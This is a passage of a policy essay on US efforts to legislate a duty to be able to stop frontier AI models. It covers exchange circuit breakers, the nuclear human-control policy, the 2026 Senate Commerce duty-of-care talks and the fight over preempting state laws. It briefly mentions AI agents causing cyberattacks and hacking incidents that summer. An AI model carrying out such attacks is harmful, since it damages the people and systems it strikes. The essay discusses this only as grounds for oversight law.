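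The exchanges have had to change the triggers several times. After the crash of October 1987, they agreed to halt trading if the Dow Jones index fell by 250 points, which was then about 12%. They later raised the limits, but share prices had risen so much by October 1997 that a fall of about 7% set off the breakers and closed the market early. The following year they switched to percentages, with the commission's approval. A fixed number of operations in an AI law will become outdated in much the same way. If Congress leaves the number to an agency, the agency can change it without a new statute.

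The comparison has limits. A share index is public and exact, but no single measurement shows when an AI model has become dangerous. An exchange also halts other people's trading, whereas a developer would be stopping its own product, so Congress should not let AI companies write their own triggers as freely as exchanges do.

HIPAA also shows the risk of delay, since most health companies did not have to follow its privacy rules until 2003, seven years after Congress passed the law. An AI statute could avoid this by setting a fixed date for a basic duty to be able to stop a model to take effect, even if the agency had not finished its detailed rule. The statute should also explicitly let the agency raise or lower the thresholds, because judges are now less likely to assume that Congress intended it to have that power.

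### The nuclear-launch precedent

Congress has already legislated on human control of AI in one narrow area, nuclear weapons. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 made it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These safeguards include the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

In 2023 Lieu and Senator Edward Markey proposed a firmer measure, a ban on spending federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control. The policy Congress adopted has no funding ban or penalty. It concerns the government's own weapons and places no duty on AI companies.

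The policy is therefore a weak precedent for a shutdown law, but it shows how to avoid the problem of definitions. It applies to one decision, whatever software is involved, so Congress did not have to decide how much computing power makes a system dangerous. Microsoft's plan for power grids worked similarly. This approach is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which can be used in thousands of decisions.

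The precedent also shows that the annual defense act can include AI rules. A Senate panel approved more such rules in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to add military safeguards to the fiscal year 2027 act.

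### The Senate Commerce talks

The most serious attempt at a bipartisan Senate bill in 2026 involved Senators Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat; and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. In early September, people close to the talks considered the bill the only one with a chance of passing before 2027, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). Thune's involvement mattered because the majority leader largely controls which bills reach the Senate floor.

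The bill would have given developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. They would have had to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators were debating whether the commerce secretary could ask companies to prove they were taking such precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

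The draft would also have let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which drew on Reuters' reporting. The company could have challenged the decision in federal court. This would have been stricter than Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, under which a model can do badly in testing and still go on sale. But a power over release would not have helped with a model already in use or one a company kept in its laboratory.

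A duty of care is more flexible than a computing threshold because what counts as reasonable can change as the technology does. A company with no means of stopping its model would struggle to argue that it had been careful. But nobody knows exactly what the duty requires until an agency or a court decides, so a broad duty works best alongside a few specific ones, such as keeping a tested off switch.

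The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Gold and Wu reported that Anthropic, some Democrats and AI safety groups were skeptical of the talks because they thought the result might let the industry regulate itself. Cruz described the aim as addressing catastrophic risks from "biological or nuclear threats". Taken literally, that would exclude cyberattacks, the kind of harm AI agents had caused that summer.

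OpenAI was the most supportive of the leading companies. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection" and wanted Congress to act before it adjourned. The company had published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June. Khan (2026) examined the blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

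Anthropic also wants a statute. After the June order, it asked for a lawful process for blocking unsafe models. In September, Amodei said at the White House that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion. Both companies have a commercial interest in a single national law, because it would be easier to follow than several state laws and they can afford to comply more easily than small competitors can. Their warnings may still be true, but this interest is a reason to read the details of any bill they support.

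By September 10, disagreements over how far to go had returned, according to Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026). At the end of the month, Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz told Everett and Gold. He said he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session. On October 7, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, released a separate framework that included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

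### Whether states could go further

The Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws, which made it harder for many supporters of regulation to accept. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, a coalition of twenty organizations asked for a strong federal floor and warned Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards.

The White House, by contrast, has proposed a framework for legislation that would preempt state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies (*White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Without an act of Congress, the administration has to challenge state laws in court. The Justice Department has joined a lawsuit that Musk's company xAI brought against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

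Congress has already refused to block state AI laws without replacing them. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation, and an attempt to put the freeze in that year's defense act also failed. Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025) reported that Lieu was then open to preemption but said state law "can't simply be replaced with nothing". He called a patchwork of state rules inefficient but thought states were justified in acting until Congress did. His upcoming bill on AI safety and testing would set a minimum standard.

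The case for a ceiling is strongest for shutdown orders. A frontier model is usually one service for the whole country, so two states could give its developer conflicting instructions. One might order the model taken offline immediately while another requires a week's notice before any hospital loses access. A single federal authority over nationwide shutdowns would prevent such conflicts.

Congress has much less reason to stop states from requiring incident reports, protecting whistleblowers or letting injured people sue. A company can send the same report to two governments, and a state may notice a danger that the federal government has ignored. Congress could therefore bar states from going beyond federal law on shutdown orders but let them add to federal requirements for most other duties.

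If preemption began when the president signed the law but the federal rules took two years to write, developers would have fewer duties during those two years than they do now. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state requirement in force until the federal rule that replaces it takes effect.

### Prospects in the lame-duck session and after

The defense authorization act, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades, is the usual way to pass a smaller measure late in the year. Members often attach bills that could not pass alone. The December 8 text of this year's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a pilot program on automated data security for AI systems.

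The negotiated bill also contains the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, three measures on exporting chips to China, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Techkoll is a Swedish news site that uses AI to write its stories. Export controls can slow foreign developers, but they don't require American developers to be able to stop their models. The bill was due before the House Rules Committee on December 9 and then for final votes in both chambers. Congressional leaders rarely allow changes to a negotiated defense bill, so any brake the negotiators left out is very unlikely to be added now.

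A separate bill has even less chance before January 3. The Senate talks would have to restart, and a bill would then need committee action, floor time and an agreement with the House, all within a few weeks. Solender noted that recent big bipartisan laws tended to follow crises. The summer's hacking incidents have so far led to letters, hearings and new proposals, but no federal law.

Democratic control in January will change the agenda more than the number of votes needed to pass a bill. Lieu expects the House to hold more hearings and votes on AI, and he has privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on it. On December 1 he told the industry, "You're gonna get regulated." In the Senate, Cantwell is well placed to succeed Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee, which would give her framework for federal testing more weight than it had in October.

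Writing safety brakes into statute may be premature while Trump can veto a bill. But each side wants something only Congress can provide. Republicans and much of the industry want preemption, and most Democrats want binding duties, so a compromise could combine the two. It could start from the September accord, in which Trump and the executives agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". A law based on the accord would probably cover internal controls and outside audits first. Supporters of a brake could try to add a shutdown duty, which costs little and doesn't give officials a new power over companies. A government stop order will be harder to pass, because many Democrats distrust the administration that would use it and Trump has promised not to restrict the industry.
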